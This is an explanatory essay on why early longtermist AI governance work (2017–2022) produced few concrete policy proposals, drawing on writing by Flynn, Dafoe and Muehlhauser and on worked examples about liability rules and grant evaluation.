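# The shortage of concrete policy proposals in early AI governance careers, 2017–2022

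## The field before 2023 and what a person in government needed from it

AI governance means the norms, laws, policies and institutions, public and private, that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. It includes the European Union's AI Act as well as a company's rule on which research results its staff may publish. Between 2017 and 2022, one small part of the field grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. People in this part of the field worried about catastrophes from AI systems far more powerful than those of the day, and they urged others who shared the worry to work in government. Some of the researchers and funders behind this advice said openly that they did not know which policies recruits should support once they got there.

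### What an official can use

Suppose a congressional aide had followed the advice, and a senator asked what the government should do about advanced AI. "Take it more seriously" would be no help, because nobody can introduce a bill to that effect. "Avoid an arms race" would not be much better, because the senator still would not know who had to do what. Yet in 2017 Carrick Flynn, who recruited researchers for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, counted avoiding an arms race among the three or four recommendations he thought robust enough to make to governments.

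Tom Kalil worked in the White House under Presidents Clinton and Obama, where many visitors told him that their subject was very important and deserved more attention. When he asked what they wanted the administration to do, they did not always have a specific answer, and he had to draw one out by asking more questions. In *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment*, Kalil describes the test he used. The President offers to call anyone on the planet on your behalf. Whom should he call, and what should he ask them to do? A good answer has the form "organization A takes action B to achieve goal C", and A must plausibly be willing and able to do B. Kalil adds that governments act through documents, such as executive orders, bills, draft rules and calls for grant applications, so an outsider who writes the document makes the decision easier.

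The Federation of American Scientists' Day One Project, which helps outsiders turn ideas into memos for the US government, asks for much the same thing. Contributors must say in under 1,000 words who the "customer" for the idea is, what steps that customer should take and what would become possible if the idea worked.

A concrete policy proposal is a recommendation that specifies who should act, what instrument they should use, and what would change, in enough detail for an official to take up. A single aim, such as avoiding an arms race, can lead to very different proposals. Flynn tentatively suggested that governments pay for joint research projects in geopolitically neutral countries. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who commented on Flynn's text, replied that a big new project might leak information and make the subject more political. Alternatively, governments could subsidise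 existing developers, with money or access to hardware, if those developers agreed to inspection. A legislator who voted for one of these plans might well oppose the other.

Brundage's alternative comes closer to something the aide could use. It has an actor (a government), an instrument (a subsidy with a condition attached) and a change (inspectors get into laboratories that had kept them out). It leaves open which agency would pay, who would inspect and what the inspectors would look for. Brundage doubted that detailed proposals would hold up at that stage, given how much the field did not know. The follow-up question on Kalil's list that troubled the field most was what evidence there is that C will follow if A does B.

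### Who was in the field

In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, Clarke (2022) guessed that only around 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. A longtermist may care more about a small cut in the risk of human extinction than about a large gain in next year's economic growth.

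Four organisations matter for what follows.

- Open Philanthropy, which now uses the name Coefficient Giving, was the main funder. Luke Muehlhauser led its grantmaking on AI governance.
- The Future of Humanity Institute was a research institute at the University of Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its governance group, GovAI, studied the politics of advanced AI and trained newcomers.
- 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want their work to do good. It published guides, podcast interviews and job listings on AI governance.
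- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. It studied matters such as the supply chain for computer chips and put its findings before policymakers.

Open Philanthropy supported the other three for different purposes, according to Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020). It funded GovAI partly for research into which goals would help and partly to find and develop talented people. It funded CSET to give governments better-informed advice, above all on great-power competition. It also supported career advice on AI policy jobs.

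The funder was concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Such AI would not have to think like a person. Muehlhauser's example, which he thought unlikely, is a few narrow systems that automate parts of nuclear command in the United States and Russia and accidentally cause a large nuclear war. The definition also explains part of the aide's trouble. Officials mostly plan for the next budget or the next election, and people in the field were asking them to prepare for something when nobody could say when it would come or what form it would take.

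### From a research question to a law

Clarke's overview sets out the work needed before an aide would have a concrete policy to propose. The work begins with strategy research, which looks for intermediate goals, such as tighter AI regulation in the United States, that should improve the eventual outcome of advanced AI. To choose between these goals, researchers need answers to larger questions, such as when transformative AI will arrive and where most of the danger lies. If it will arrive soon, slowly training a generation of experts looks like a poor plan. If most of the danger comes from AI systems that pursue aims their makers don't want, governance should concentrate on the first organisations able to build them.

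Clarke calls the next kind of work tactics research, in which researchers start with a goal and look for a plan to achieve it. One of his examples is the Windfall Clause, a scheme for AI companies to commit in advance to sharing extremely large profits. Its designers hoped it would reduce inequality and weaken the incentive to race. Another example is a set of methods developers could use to let outsiders check the claims they make about their own systems.

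Policy development turns the plan into a request that a policymaker can act on. Somebody has to decide exactly what to ask for and how to word it, taking into account anything in the setting that might make it fail. For example, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, advocated a commitment to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. Whoever drafts that commitment must decide whether a defence ministry should adopt it as an internal rule, a legislature should write it into law, or the nuclear powers should declare it jointly. They must also decide whether it covers software that only sorts incoming sensor data. The drafter has to settle these questions, which a strategist can leave open, because a small loophole, as Clarke notes, can make a regulation useless.

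After that, advocates work out who should make the request, to whom, and when, and civil servants or companies carry out the resulting policy. Clarke adds field-building, which means recruiting and training people for all of these jobs and has no fixed place in the sequence. He also warns that later steps can affect earlier ones. An advocate who learns that a ministry has no authority over a question sends the proposal back to its drafters for revision, and researchers do better when they know what is politically possible.

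One reader who replied to Clarke doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet made it all the way from research to policy, and asked for examples from climate or nuclear policy. Muehlhauser had already described a nuclear one. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force, for which Ash Carter and his colleagues wrote a report on who would control the arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, whose staff were already working on a similar scheme. Later that year the two senators introduced a bill that Carter had helped to draft. It became the Nunn-Lugar Act, which provided hundreds of millions of dollars and scientific expertise to help former Soviet states decommission their stockpiles. By 2013 the programme had disposed of more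 than 7,600 warheads.

The Act's history includes every step from the study to the dismantled missile, and the same people worked on several of those steps. Muehlhauser cites the Act only as proof that governing a technology can do a great deal of good, and does not claim that AI resembles loose warheads. The two differ in ways that bear on the whole dispute. The warheads existed, inspectors could count them, and nobody needed a research programme to establish that fewer unguarded ones would be better.

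AI governance had no such firm starting point. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might increase it by giving the lead to countries with lower safety standards. This is sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm, rather than not knowing whether it can be achieved. An aide can find out whether a bill will pass by trying to pass it, but when the sign is uncertain, passing it may do harm.

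Strategic clarity, as the field called it, would remove this doubt. It means knowing enough about how AI may develop, and what would help, to say which intermediate goals are worth pursuing. A person who had it could tell the senator whether to vote for the stricter rule, and why. Muehlhauser wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that his organisation could have enough clarity to spend heavily on a goal without a consensus among experts, though he expected clarity and consensus to go together.

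People were also slow to guess at policies because they worried about path dependence, in which an early decision makes later alternatives harder to reach. A legislature that has just passed a strict liability rule for AI accidents, after a long campaign, will not readily pass the opposite rule two years later just because the campaigners have changed their minds. A bad first proposal could therefore do more harm than wasting the time spent on it.

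### The missing link

People found that the field lacked policy development, and Jade Leung noticed this early. Flynn's 2017 scheme had strategy research at one end and implementation at the other. Commenting on his draft, Leung asked where policy research fit in, by which she meant surveying the mechanisms that could put a strategy into effect and analysing which were most viable, before anyone started building alliances or negotiating. Flynn published the comment and agreed that it pointed to an important gap in his terms. The comment alone proves little about what people were doing, since they could have been doing this work without a separate term for it, but it suggests that in 2017 the step between knowing the goal and lobbying for it was easy to overlook.

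By 2022 the field had produced a little policy work. Clarke could point to the proposal on nuclear command, a paper on how governments might monitor AI development, and comments that effective altruist organisations had submitted on the EU's AI Act. Most of these aimed to give governments a general capacity to handle AI problems as they arose. Clarke thought this was right for the time because the future of AI was so uncertain, but he also wanted people to push specific ideas that were obviously good.

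The supply of proposals looked poorer from outside the field. Yglesias (2022), in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, complained that as a policy columnist he wanted someone to tell him what to do, and that the answer had long been "worry more". He thought an appropriate set of rules was hard to specify and would have to reach every AI researcher in the world. He was encouraged when he found a company he could name, the Dutch firm ASML, which alone makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. This is one columnist's impression, and he may have missed work that specialists knew. But he follows policy for a living and was looking for proposals, so he is a fair stand-in for the aide, who would have found no more than he did unless specialists had made contact.

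In 2017, Flynn's answer for the aide was that most work on specific policies would have to wait until researchers had sorted out the strategic questions. In the meantime, Flynn advised people with the rare talent for that research to do it.

Most people do not have that talent, and the advice for them was to build career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that would let them achieve more later. Three years on the staff of a Senate committee, for example, teach a person how a bill moves through Congress and give them colleagues they can call on afterward. On this view, an aide with nothing to propose is not wasting time, provided that proposals arrive while the aide is still in a position to use them.

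Others thought enough was already known to start advocating for policies. *AI & Policy 1/3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, asked which policies were worth pursuing while the effects of transformative AI remained so uncertain, and argued for improving government institutions. An aide who accepted that argument could have started work on this immediately.

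## The view that strategy research had to come first

The case for leaving specific policies until later comes mainly from one text, Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), an Effective Altruism Forum post for people who wanted to work on AI. Flynn was then the project manager of the Future of Humanity Institute's AI strategy programme. He was also the founding assistant director of GovAI and later became a research fellow at CSET, according to his Brookings contributor page, *Carrick Flynn*. He offered the post as his best guess and expected that he might change his mind. It now opens with "No longer endorsed", without explanation, so we can't tell from it which parts Flynn has since given up. It is still good evidence of what people near the centre of the field believed in 2017.

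### Why policy had to wait

Flynn began by calling the questions entangled and under-defined. They included how AI would develop technically, whether power would end up with one actor or several, how arms races work, and how open researchers should be about their results. These questions are hard to answer separately. Whether a laboratory should publish its methods depends partly on how dangerous a close race would be. That depends on how quickly a technical lead turns into military or economic power, which depends in turn on what the technology turns out to be. Strategists in 2017 could not simplify the problem as an economist estimating the effect of a tax does, by holding most other factors fixed, because they could not say which factors to hold fixed.

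Flynn thought few people could make progress on disentanglement research, his term for turning vague, interlocking questions into ones that people can study. He had tried it and failed, and had watched cleverer people struggle. He compared the ability to an aptitude for languages or mathematics, and thought that people with other talents did not reliably have it. He could recognise good work once it was finished, and usually cited Nick Bostrom's as an example, but he could not say how Bostrom did it. The only sign he knew of that someone would do it well was that they had done so before.

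Until such people made headway, policy implementation was "mostly stalled". Flynn gave examples of what nobody could yet answer:

- Should intellectual property law for machine learning be tighter or looser?
- Should there be a national AI laboratory?
- Should the government spend more on AI research?
- How should it regulate lethal autonomous weapons?
- Should developers be strictly liable for AI accidents?

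An official could turn any of these into a bill within months. Flynn worried that the bill might move policy in the wrong direction and would then stay in place because of path dependence. He added that starting an arms race is much easier than stopping one.

Flynn also distrusted the instincts people bring from ordinary politics. He had heard thoughtful people argue that openness, competition law, government regulation and campaigns against autonomous weapons might be bad in this setting, and others argue that invasive surveillance, more concentrated industries and weaker cybersecurity might be good. Nobody held these positions firmly, and Flynn found all of them counter-intuitive, but they still made him unwilling to pick a side by habit.

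Flynn thought a handful of researchers mattered so much because one advance in clarifying a question could create work for dozens or hundreds of others. Once a question is clear, people with ordinary training in law or economics can study it. Their results should give the field a direction and lead to specific recommendations, which many more people can then carry into government. This is why he gave the talented few and the majority such different advice.

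A calculation with invented numbers shows when the argument holds. Suppose a law does 10 units of good if its sponsors have judged it correctly and 10 units of harm if they haven't. If they are equally likely to be right or wrong, the expected benefit of passing it is zero. If two years of research raises their chance of being right to 70%, the expected benefit rises to 7 − 3 = 4 units. Research should then come first, provided that the two-year delay does less than 4 units of harm.

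Now suppose the sponsors start out 90 per cent sure. Passing the law at once is worth 9 − 1 = 8 units, and research that makes them 95 per cent sure adds only 1 more. A small loss from delay would then make waiting a mistake. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how close to even the odds were, and Flynn's evidence on this is thin. He described the arguments against regulation and openness as tentative and weak, and a weak argument should not lower anyone's confidence from 90 per cent to 50.

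The people who reviewed his draft disagreed about a different part of the calculation: how much the research would improve the odds. Flynn reported that they mostly accepted disentanglement as a real kind of research, though some doubted that it was central. They differed over how many well-defined questions were already available to work on, and how far answering them would go towards sound policy. If there were plenty of these questions, the field needed ordinary researchers more than it needed another researcher like Bostrom.

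### The recommendations that seemed safe

Flynn allowed a few exceptions. He thought governments could safely fund safety research, commit to a principle that AI should serve the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added the joint research projects in neutral countries, which he wanted to have open membership and the same commitment to the common good. One reviewer warned him that even this short list might be controversial.

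Funding safety research is the closest of these to something an aide could use, since it is clear who would pay and through what policy instrument. It also illustrates the distinction Flynn was drawing. He considered it an open question whether to spend more on AI research in general, presumably because the money would speed up dangerous as well as useful work. Money for safety research seemed much less likely to backfire.

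The other suggestions on the list held up because they were too general to be easily wrong. Brundage's doubts about the joint projects concerned their details, and none of the other suggestions had any institutional detail to doubt.

### Sorting policies by scenario

Ben Garfinkel, another researcher who commented on the draft, gave the clearest example of what disentanglement might produce. He asked which scenarios for AI development were plausible and how their policy implications differed. AI might improve steadily and piecemeal, as industrial machinery did, or a breakthrough might suddenly take it from roughly the systems of 2017 to systems better than people at nearly everything. Garfinkel thought something unlike either extreme was more likely. With a good list of scenarios, researchers could say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. He wrote that nobody could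 do this yet. Several prominent thinkers had different pictures of the future and had trouble even explaining them to one another.

Strict liability, from Flynn's list, is an example. Under it, a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care. Neither Flynn nor Garfinkel worked this example through, and the figures are invented. The developer here has assets of $10 billion.

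Suppose first that AI improves gradually and that a typical accident costs $100 million. A $5 million safety measure cuts the chance of an accident from 10 to 2 per cent. This saves the developer $8 million in expected damages (8 per cent of $100 million), so the developer buys it. Courts hear a series of cases, insurers learn which practices are dangerous, and the legislature can correct the rule if it works badly.

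Now suppose that capabilities jump and that the first serious accident would cost $1 trillion. A measure costing $200 million would cut the chance of that accident from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. This reduction is worth 0.9 per cent of $1 trillion, or $9 billion, to society. But the developer owns only $10 billion and can't pay out more than that, so the reduction is worth only $90 million to the developer, which is less than the measure costs. The developer therefore doesn't buy it. A rule that applied before release, such as a compulsory inspection, would do more than liability.

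In Garfinkel's form, strict liability helps in the gradual scenario and does little in the sudden one. It could even do harm in the sudden scenario if legislators who had just passed it thought they had dealt with the subject and refused to consider inspections. An official who could not tell which scenario was coming might reasonably ask for both strict liability and inspections. Sorting policies by scenario can therefore be useful before anyone has settled how AI will develop. Flynn's picture of a field waiting for the overall strategy to become clear rather obscures this. The illustration is easy because it changes only the speed of progress and the size of the accident. Real scenarios also differ in who leads, what governments know and whether rivals cooperate.

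*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), GovAI's research agenda, starts with the speed of AI progress. Allan Dafoe, who led GovAI, put this question first because a sudden, general advance would make much of the other proposed research useless. For example, there would be little point in working out the order in which dangerous capabilities will appear if they all arrive at once.

He listed several ways a jump could happen, and gave one of them as a formula. Suppose progress depends on three inputs and equals the smallest of them:

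f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z)

If X is 0 while Y and Z are both 1, progress is 0. If X then rises to 1, progress jumps from 0 to 1. X was a bottleneck, and Y and Z had been accumulating unused. If X is an algorithm and Z is computing power, the world may have many chips before anyone finds the algorithm that makes full use of them. Counting the chips as well would give an official some warning of the jump, which watching only what AI systems can do would not. However, Dafoe noted that technical progress has usually been gradual and uneven, which supports those who doubt there will be a jump.

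### What the research agenda covered

Dafoe divided the field into clusters, using an analogy to building a city. Research on the technical landscape is like studying the price and strength of steel. Research on AI politics is like finding out what the developers, residents and businesses want and how they might harm each other while pursuing it. Research on ideal governance is like drawing up master plans that they could all accept. The draft that Flynn quoted in 2017 had a fourth cluster, AI policy, for crafting the policies that would build the city. The agenda that Dafoe published in August 2018 has only the first three, so newcomers who used it as a guide to the field that year would not have found the cluster an aide would have turned to first. Policy was back in the slides of a talk by Dafoe (2019), where it meant translating long-term goals into "concrete near-term policy actions".

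The agenda does contain an example of disentanglement. "Avoid an arms race" was one of Flynn's safe recommendations, and Dafoe broke the subject into parts. One common belief was that close races are more dangerous, because a leader who is only slightly ahead has more reason to skimp on safety. Dafoe asked whether this holds in general, and pointed to an economic model of a technology race in which competition is fiercest when the competitors are far apart. The answer affects Flynn's question about intellectual property. If close races are more dangerous, tighter protection might help by stopping the leader's methods from spreading; otherwise, the case for it is much weaker.

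Dafoe did something similar for international agreements, where he suggested six conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- The parties see a strong interest in agreeing.
- They otherwise trust each other.
- They agree on what would count as compliance.
- They can check compliance quickly and publicly.
- A party whose partner cheats does not lose much.
- The temptation to cheat is low.

He thought AI looked worse than other fields on the last four. It might do better on the first if governments came to see the danger, and on the second because he judged relations between China and the West to be fairly cooperative compared with other arms races. He also thought technical invention might make it easier to check compliance and limit the damage from cheating. This gives engineers a specific task, which is to find ways for one country to check what another is doing with AI. Flynn described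 this process of narrowing a large question into a smaller one that other people can work on.

Parts of the agenda came close to a proposal. Dafoe described four kinds of international body, each stronger than the last. The first would set safety standards, the second would also verify compliance and authorise sanctions, the third could enforce the rules itself, and the fourth would control the dangerous technology and hold a monopoly on it. He called the first "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible". This is more definite than anything on Flynn's list. A diplomat would still need to know who should found the agency, under what treaty, and what its first standard should require, but it isn't obvious that any of those questions had to wait for an answer about how suddenly AI would arrive.

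Dafoe did not rank the questions in his agenda. He warned readers not to expect strong advice about priorities, because he thought the field needed a vast range of work and people should specialise in what suited them. He also called ideal governance the least developed part of the agenda and of the field. Flynn wrote as if one problem had to be solved before other work could proceed, whereas Dafoe's agenda reads more like a list of several dozen jobs that people could start in almost any order.

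### Research as a way of producing experts

Two years later, Dafoe gave a different reason for doing research early, one that did not depend on finished recommendations. In *AI Governance*, an essay with the same main title as the agenda, Dafoe (2020) contrasted two accounts of how research does good. On the product model, its value lies in the answers, as with research on a vaccine. On the field-building model, most of the value lies in how the work benefits the researchers and their field. The researchers gain competence and the standing to be heard, and the field gets a supply of trained newcomers. Dafoe guessed that about 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research came from things other than the research product. He put the share above half for technical research on AI safety.

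Dafoe reasoned that a head of state, a general or a company director will at some point have to make a decision, and that earlier research helps if it has left behind something that person can use, which may be a technical solution or, equally, an adviser they trust. He considered the international control of AI one of the most important problems in the field, but predicted that any plan for it written many years in advance was almost certain to fail, because too much would depend on details that nobody could foresee. He still expected that people who had tried to write such a plan would be much better placed to write the next one quickly.

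Dafoe supported this with the example of the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others see early that the world would need some form of global control. But what happened in 1945 and 1946 depended on things no one could have worked out in advance, such as bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage, the technical details of making a bomb, and the characters of a few officials. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, took technically brilliant people to produce. General Leslie Groves nearly stopped it, and in Dafoe's view Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it poorly. An expert who wanted to help had to know the subject, adapt to events and have access to the people making the decisions.

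The shortage of proposals is therefore a less serious failure on Dafoe's account than on Flynn's. Flynn valued research because it would lead to recommendations, so if none came, the wait had been for nothing. On Dafoe's account, a programme could go years without producing a usable recommendation and still do most of its good, for example by ensuring that an aide with no bill to propose knew whom to call when a senator asked for advice.

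But such a programme is hard to judge. If a research group publishes little that officials can use, its leaders can always reply that they have been training people. The 80 per cent figure is also Dafoe's own estimate, with no calculation behind it, and he led an organisation that trained people. He did qualify the argument, saying that most researchers should still aim to produce good research, since that is how they acquire the expertise. He also said that the product model is more appropriate when a problem becomes clearer and more urgent and needs a written solution.

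The essay also gives a reason to doubt that the bottleneck Flynn described would clear in the way he hoped. If plans made far in advance nearly always fail, years of strategy research will not show clearly which policies are right. The details will arrive late, and somebody will have to draft policies in a hurry.

### Objections to the method

Readers of Flynn's post had trouble picturing the work he wanted them to do. One searched the websites of two research institutes, including Flynn's own, for the word "disentanglement", found nothing, and asked for a list of open questions and three examples of good disentanglement research, each with a short summary. Another wanted a simple toy example. Flynn had expected this difficulty. In an endnote, he wrote that his best advice was to read around, find a topic and "do magic", and then handed over to Jade Leung. She suggested, among other things,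 a conceptual model of one part of the field that set out the variables and the links between them. A reply in the discussion offered the economist Ronald Coase and the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling as models, which gave a sense of the standard but hardly a method that a graduate student could follow.

The vagueness matters because, on Flynn's account, the whole field was waiting for people with a rare ability that nobody could teach or detect in advance. Another reader pointed out that his article both drew attention to the problem and put people off helping with it. As an easy remedy, this reader suggested asking a proven researcher such as Bostrom to set an essay question of a page or two and grade the answers. Flynn had encouraged people to try a problem on their own and send in the result if it went well, but this informal test had no set question or marking scheme.

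AI strategy depends on how governments, companies and academic communities behave, and one reader made the more serious objection that people learn how such organisations work by dealing with them. The reader, who had experience of the medical establishment, thought that if ten clever effective altruists sat down to produce a tidy, exhaustive set of hypotheses about it, they would come up with nonsense that an experienced insider could refute in minutes. Leung had suggested this kind of exercise for AI scenarios. On this view, the field should put less weight on disentanglement and more on working inside the relevant institutions, even on unimportant issues.

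The objection is strong for questions that an insider could answer and a philosopher could not, such as whether a ministry would accept foreign inspectors, or how it would treat a company that asked for protection from competition law. It is weak for questions such as whether AI progress will be sudden, which nobody will answer by working in a ministry. Dafoe's account of 1945 and 1946 supports the reader here, since so much depended on the people and the bargaining. Flynn also wanted people with high-level experience of policy, diplomacy and defence to contribute to strategy research, along with lawyers, forecasters and specialists on China. But he treated them as the second need, after the disentanglers, while the reader would have put them first.

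People also disagreed about whether the researchers should work in the same place. Flynn thought they would ideally cluster in one or more groups, and his own programme was trying to become the first. One reader preferred that people develop their own ways of seeing the problem separately. If several people independently concluded that governments should take some step, their agreement would be much stronger evidence for it than agreement among colleagues who had read the same few books and talked every day. The same concern applies to Flynn's report of a "wide consensus" against proposing policies too early, since he drew it from a small community in which many people knew one another.

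Later work suggests that the disentangling went slowly. Six years after Flynn's post, the literature review *Advanced AI governance* (2023) still found that people inside and outside the field were unclear about its different research programmes. This confusion was about who was studying what, a less serious problem than not knowing which policies would help. The review also described a community that was already putting forward concrete proposals, so some people had evidently stopped waiting for the disentangling to finish.

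Others still think the foundational research is missing. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) restates the research-first view, with RAND, the American research organisation, as its precedent. In its account, nobody could have governed nuclear weapons without concepts such as deterrence, crisis stability and second-strike capability, which RAND and affiliated researchers developed over roughly fifteen years. The Technology Policy Institute sees no comparable vocabulary for AI and proposes creating one at a new institute with about fourteen resident scholars and a budget of some $12 million a year. The scholars would study actors, incentives and institutions, and would not need access to AI companies' models. The proposal's backers have a reason to describe the gap as wide, since they are seeking support for a new institution.

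The comparison also suggests that such research can take fifteen years. A programme of that length begun when Flynn published his post would finish in 2032. In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave roughly a 10 per cent chance of radically transformative capabilities within a decade and 25 per cent within two. He warned that such forecasts were not especially reliable, but anyone who accepted them in 2018 had to allow for a real chance that the decisions would be needed before the research was done.

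## Why the main funder could not say which policies to support

Flynn was a researcher describing work that other researchers had yet to do. Open Philanthropy had a more practical reason to want an answer, because it had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good ways to spend its money for AI governance. If anyone had known which policies would help, its grantmakers would have gained by finding that person and paying for the work. Muehlhauser explained the difficulty in his 2020 account of the grants and again in a more personal post in July 2021 for readers who already shared his concerns. The admission is fairly credible because he had little to gain from saying that his programme could not use its money as fast as it wanted to.

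### Goals that could help or harm

In 2020, Muehlhauser gave faster AI development, along with tighter regulation, as an example of a goal that could turn out to be good or bad. Faster progress might speed up economic growth, which may make politics more cooperative because one group can gain without another losing. But it might also leave less time to develop, test and put in place the safeguards that transformative AI would need.

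The question of speed matters to an aide because it affects bills on many other subjects. Suppose a bill requires developers to get a licence before training a very large system, which would delay each new system by a year. People who think slower progress is safer will see the delay as a benefit, in addition to any problems the inspectors catch, while people who think it is more dangerous will see the delay as a drawback. They could agree on exactly how the licence would work and still vote differently, so better drafting would not resolve their disagreement.

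In a footnote, Muehlhauser said that his organisation had no concrete list of the goals it favoured. It had come to support a few, but its expectations about how any goal would affect the eventual outcome were still changing a great deal as it learned more. He also said he had met sign uncertainty more often in governance than in some of the funder's other areas, such as technical work on AI alignment (making AI systems reliably do what their designers want). He did not say why, but one likely reason is that companies and rival governments react to a law in ways that can undo its benefits or even make it harmful, whereas a better method of testing a system provokes less reaction.

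### What a chance of harm does to a grant

Muehlhauser worked through the effect with two imaginary grants of $1 million each. In one, there is a 60 per cent chance that nothing much happens and a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. The expected value is:

(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units

The funder is paying $25,000 for each unit. The other grant has the same 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units, but it also has a 20 per cent chance of destroying 100 units, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that nothing happens:

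(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units

Each unit now costs $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to do a lot of good as a lot of harm, but it is only half as cost-effective.

The funder then compares that price with what its money could buy elsewhere. Muehlhauser did not state a limit in these units, so this example uses $30,000 a unit. The harmless grant is within that limit and the risky one exceeds it. At that limit, $1 million has to buy at least 33 units, so a grant with a 40 per cent chance of success can carry no more than about a 7 per cent chance of an equally large harm. Grants that achieve nothing are much easier to accept than grants that backfire. Open Philanthropy practised "hits-based giving", in which a funder expects many grants to achieve nothing and relies on a few very large successes to make up for them. A grant that backfires wastes the money and also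 cancels out some of those successes.

The example also favors risky grants, because the harm in it is no larger than the benefit. If the harm were 200 units instead of 100, the expected value of the second grant would be zero. Nobody in AI governance had a record of past cases from which to estimate the size or probability of the harm.

Coefficient Giving's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* explains how the organisation set a threshold for grants meant to help people alive today. The organisation started with cash gifts to very poor people through the charity GiveDirectly. Recipients lived on about $290 a year, against more than $34,000 per person in the United States. If doubling anyone's income does them the same amount of good, then $34,000 can double the income of one American for a year or, after overheads, of about 106 recipients. On that assumption, a dollar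 given through GiveDirectly does roughly 100 times as much good as a dollar given to an average American. A grant to improve American policy therefore had to produce at least $100 of benefit for each dollar spent, or the funder would do more good by giving the money away as cash.

The bar then rose because GiveWell, which researches charities, kept finding health programmes that it thought were 5 to 15 times as effective as cash. This suggested a bar nearer to 1,000 times. Coefficient Giving looked at 33 of its larger grants in American policy and scientific research, for which staff had made rough estimates in advance. All 33 cleared the old bar, but only eight cleared the new one. Coefficient Giving warned that even these estimates were probably too optimistic, because the staff who made them already wanted to recommend the grants.

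None of those policy grants was for AI governance. Open Philanthropy used a separate threshold for grants aimed at the long-run future, and in 2021 it was still working out what it should be. Outsiders therefore could not check whether a particular AI policy had fallen short of the threshold, or by how much.

### Three bottlenecks

In July 2021 Muehlhauser named three obstacles to spending more on AI governance:

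- Very few people were sympathetic to longtermism. He guessed a few thousand worldwide, and only some of them had the skills and interest to work on AI governance.
- Nobody had enough strategic clarity, or could forecast well enough, to know which intermediate goals would give a high return, or even which would do more good than harm.
- It was hard to define research projects that would supply this clarity if the people doing the research were not longtermists themselves.

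These obstacles made one another worse. Because longtermists were so scarce, most of the governance money went to people who, as far as he knew, did not share that outlook and might never have heard of it. A lawyer can draft a good treaty clause without any view about the far future, but someone has to explain what the clause should achieve. The funder did not know, and there were too few longtermists, the people best placed to find out.

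Muehlhauser based his view of strategic clarity partly on hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans of the field. They agreed very little about which goals would do more good than harm, and they also disagreed about more basic questions. One was whether faster or slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. Another was whether anyone could reliably give human values to an AI system that was better than people at a broad range of tasks, if developers built it without a fundamentally new method. They also disagreed about how AI was most likely to lead to a catastrophe or to an extremely good future.

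The right policy depends on the answer to the second question. If developers can make such a system safe, a sensible government might require them to do the necessary work and check that they have done it. If they can't, those checks will achieve little, and the government should focus on preventing anyone from building the system. Two veterans who disagreed on this question could have given an aide incompatible drafts of the same bill.

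The evidence for this disagreement is one participant's account of private conversations. He did not survey the veterans or publish a list of the goals they had discussed, so readers could not tell how many modest proposals the veterans had considered. He thought agreement might even have declined over the previous few years, possibly because the field had gained more veterans and therefore more opinions. If so, the decline would not show that people understood the subject less well.

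Muehlhauser thought it had been easier to reach agreement or clarity in biosecurity, where Open Philanthropy also took a longtermist view in its work on preventing pandemics. The funder's long time horizon therefore can't fully explain why it found goals harder to choose in AI. He attributed the lack of consensus on AI to a real lack of clarity on the fundamental questions.

The third bottleneck is less obvious, since funders often commission research from people who do not share their motives. Muehlhauser argued that people approach the same question differently depending on the outcome they care about. Take limits on exports of advanced computer chips, an example that is not his. A trade economist might estimate the lost sales, the growth of foreign chipmakers and the effect on military power over ten years. A longtermist would want to know whether the limits made the eventual builders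 of transformative AI more or less likely to rush. The economist could do excellent work without addressing that question. To prevent this, the funder would have to specify in advance which effects mattered, which would require much of the clarity it lacked. He added that, in a minority of cases, the research might also produce information that was dangerous to spread.

Yet his list of the most informative work since 2015 included CSET's studies of the computer chip supply chain, which CSET wrote for policymakers concerned with national security. The rest of the list was research on the timing and effects of advanced AI, from the AI company OpenAI and Open Philanthropy itself, and a book by the economist Robin Hanson. He thought some recent work had added a little clarity, but not enough to show which goals were robustly good. Several people, including him, had tried to do better over the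 years without clearly succeeding.

### What the money bought instead

Open Philanthropy kept making grants without a list of goals. The lack of one affected what the grants were for more than whether it made them. Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that it had made since 2015 at least partly for their effect on AI governance. By his rough estimates, 22 of them went almost entirely to governance, and 14 of those 22 dated from 2020.

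The funder spent some of its money on research meant to reduce the uncertainty. Muehlhauser also named work, funded by his organisation or not, that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome, including early studies of ways for AI developers or countries to cooperate, analyses of how competition could lead to accidents, and data on where AI researchers worked. He presumed that each had helped only very slightly, and said there was usually some doubt about whether even this work had done more good than harm.

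In January 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded a far larger grant, $55 million over five years, to launch CSET. According to its published account of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, demands for government action on AI would probably become more frequent if research kept advancing quickly. Whether that action helped would depend on details that were hard to foresee, so good advice could be decisive. The funder also thought that national security officials often focused too much on keeping a technological lead, which does not prevent accidents and could make an arms race worse.

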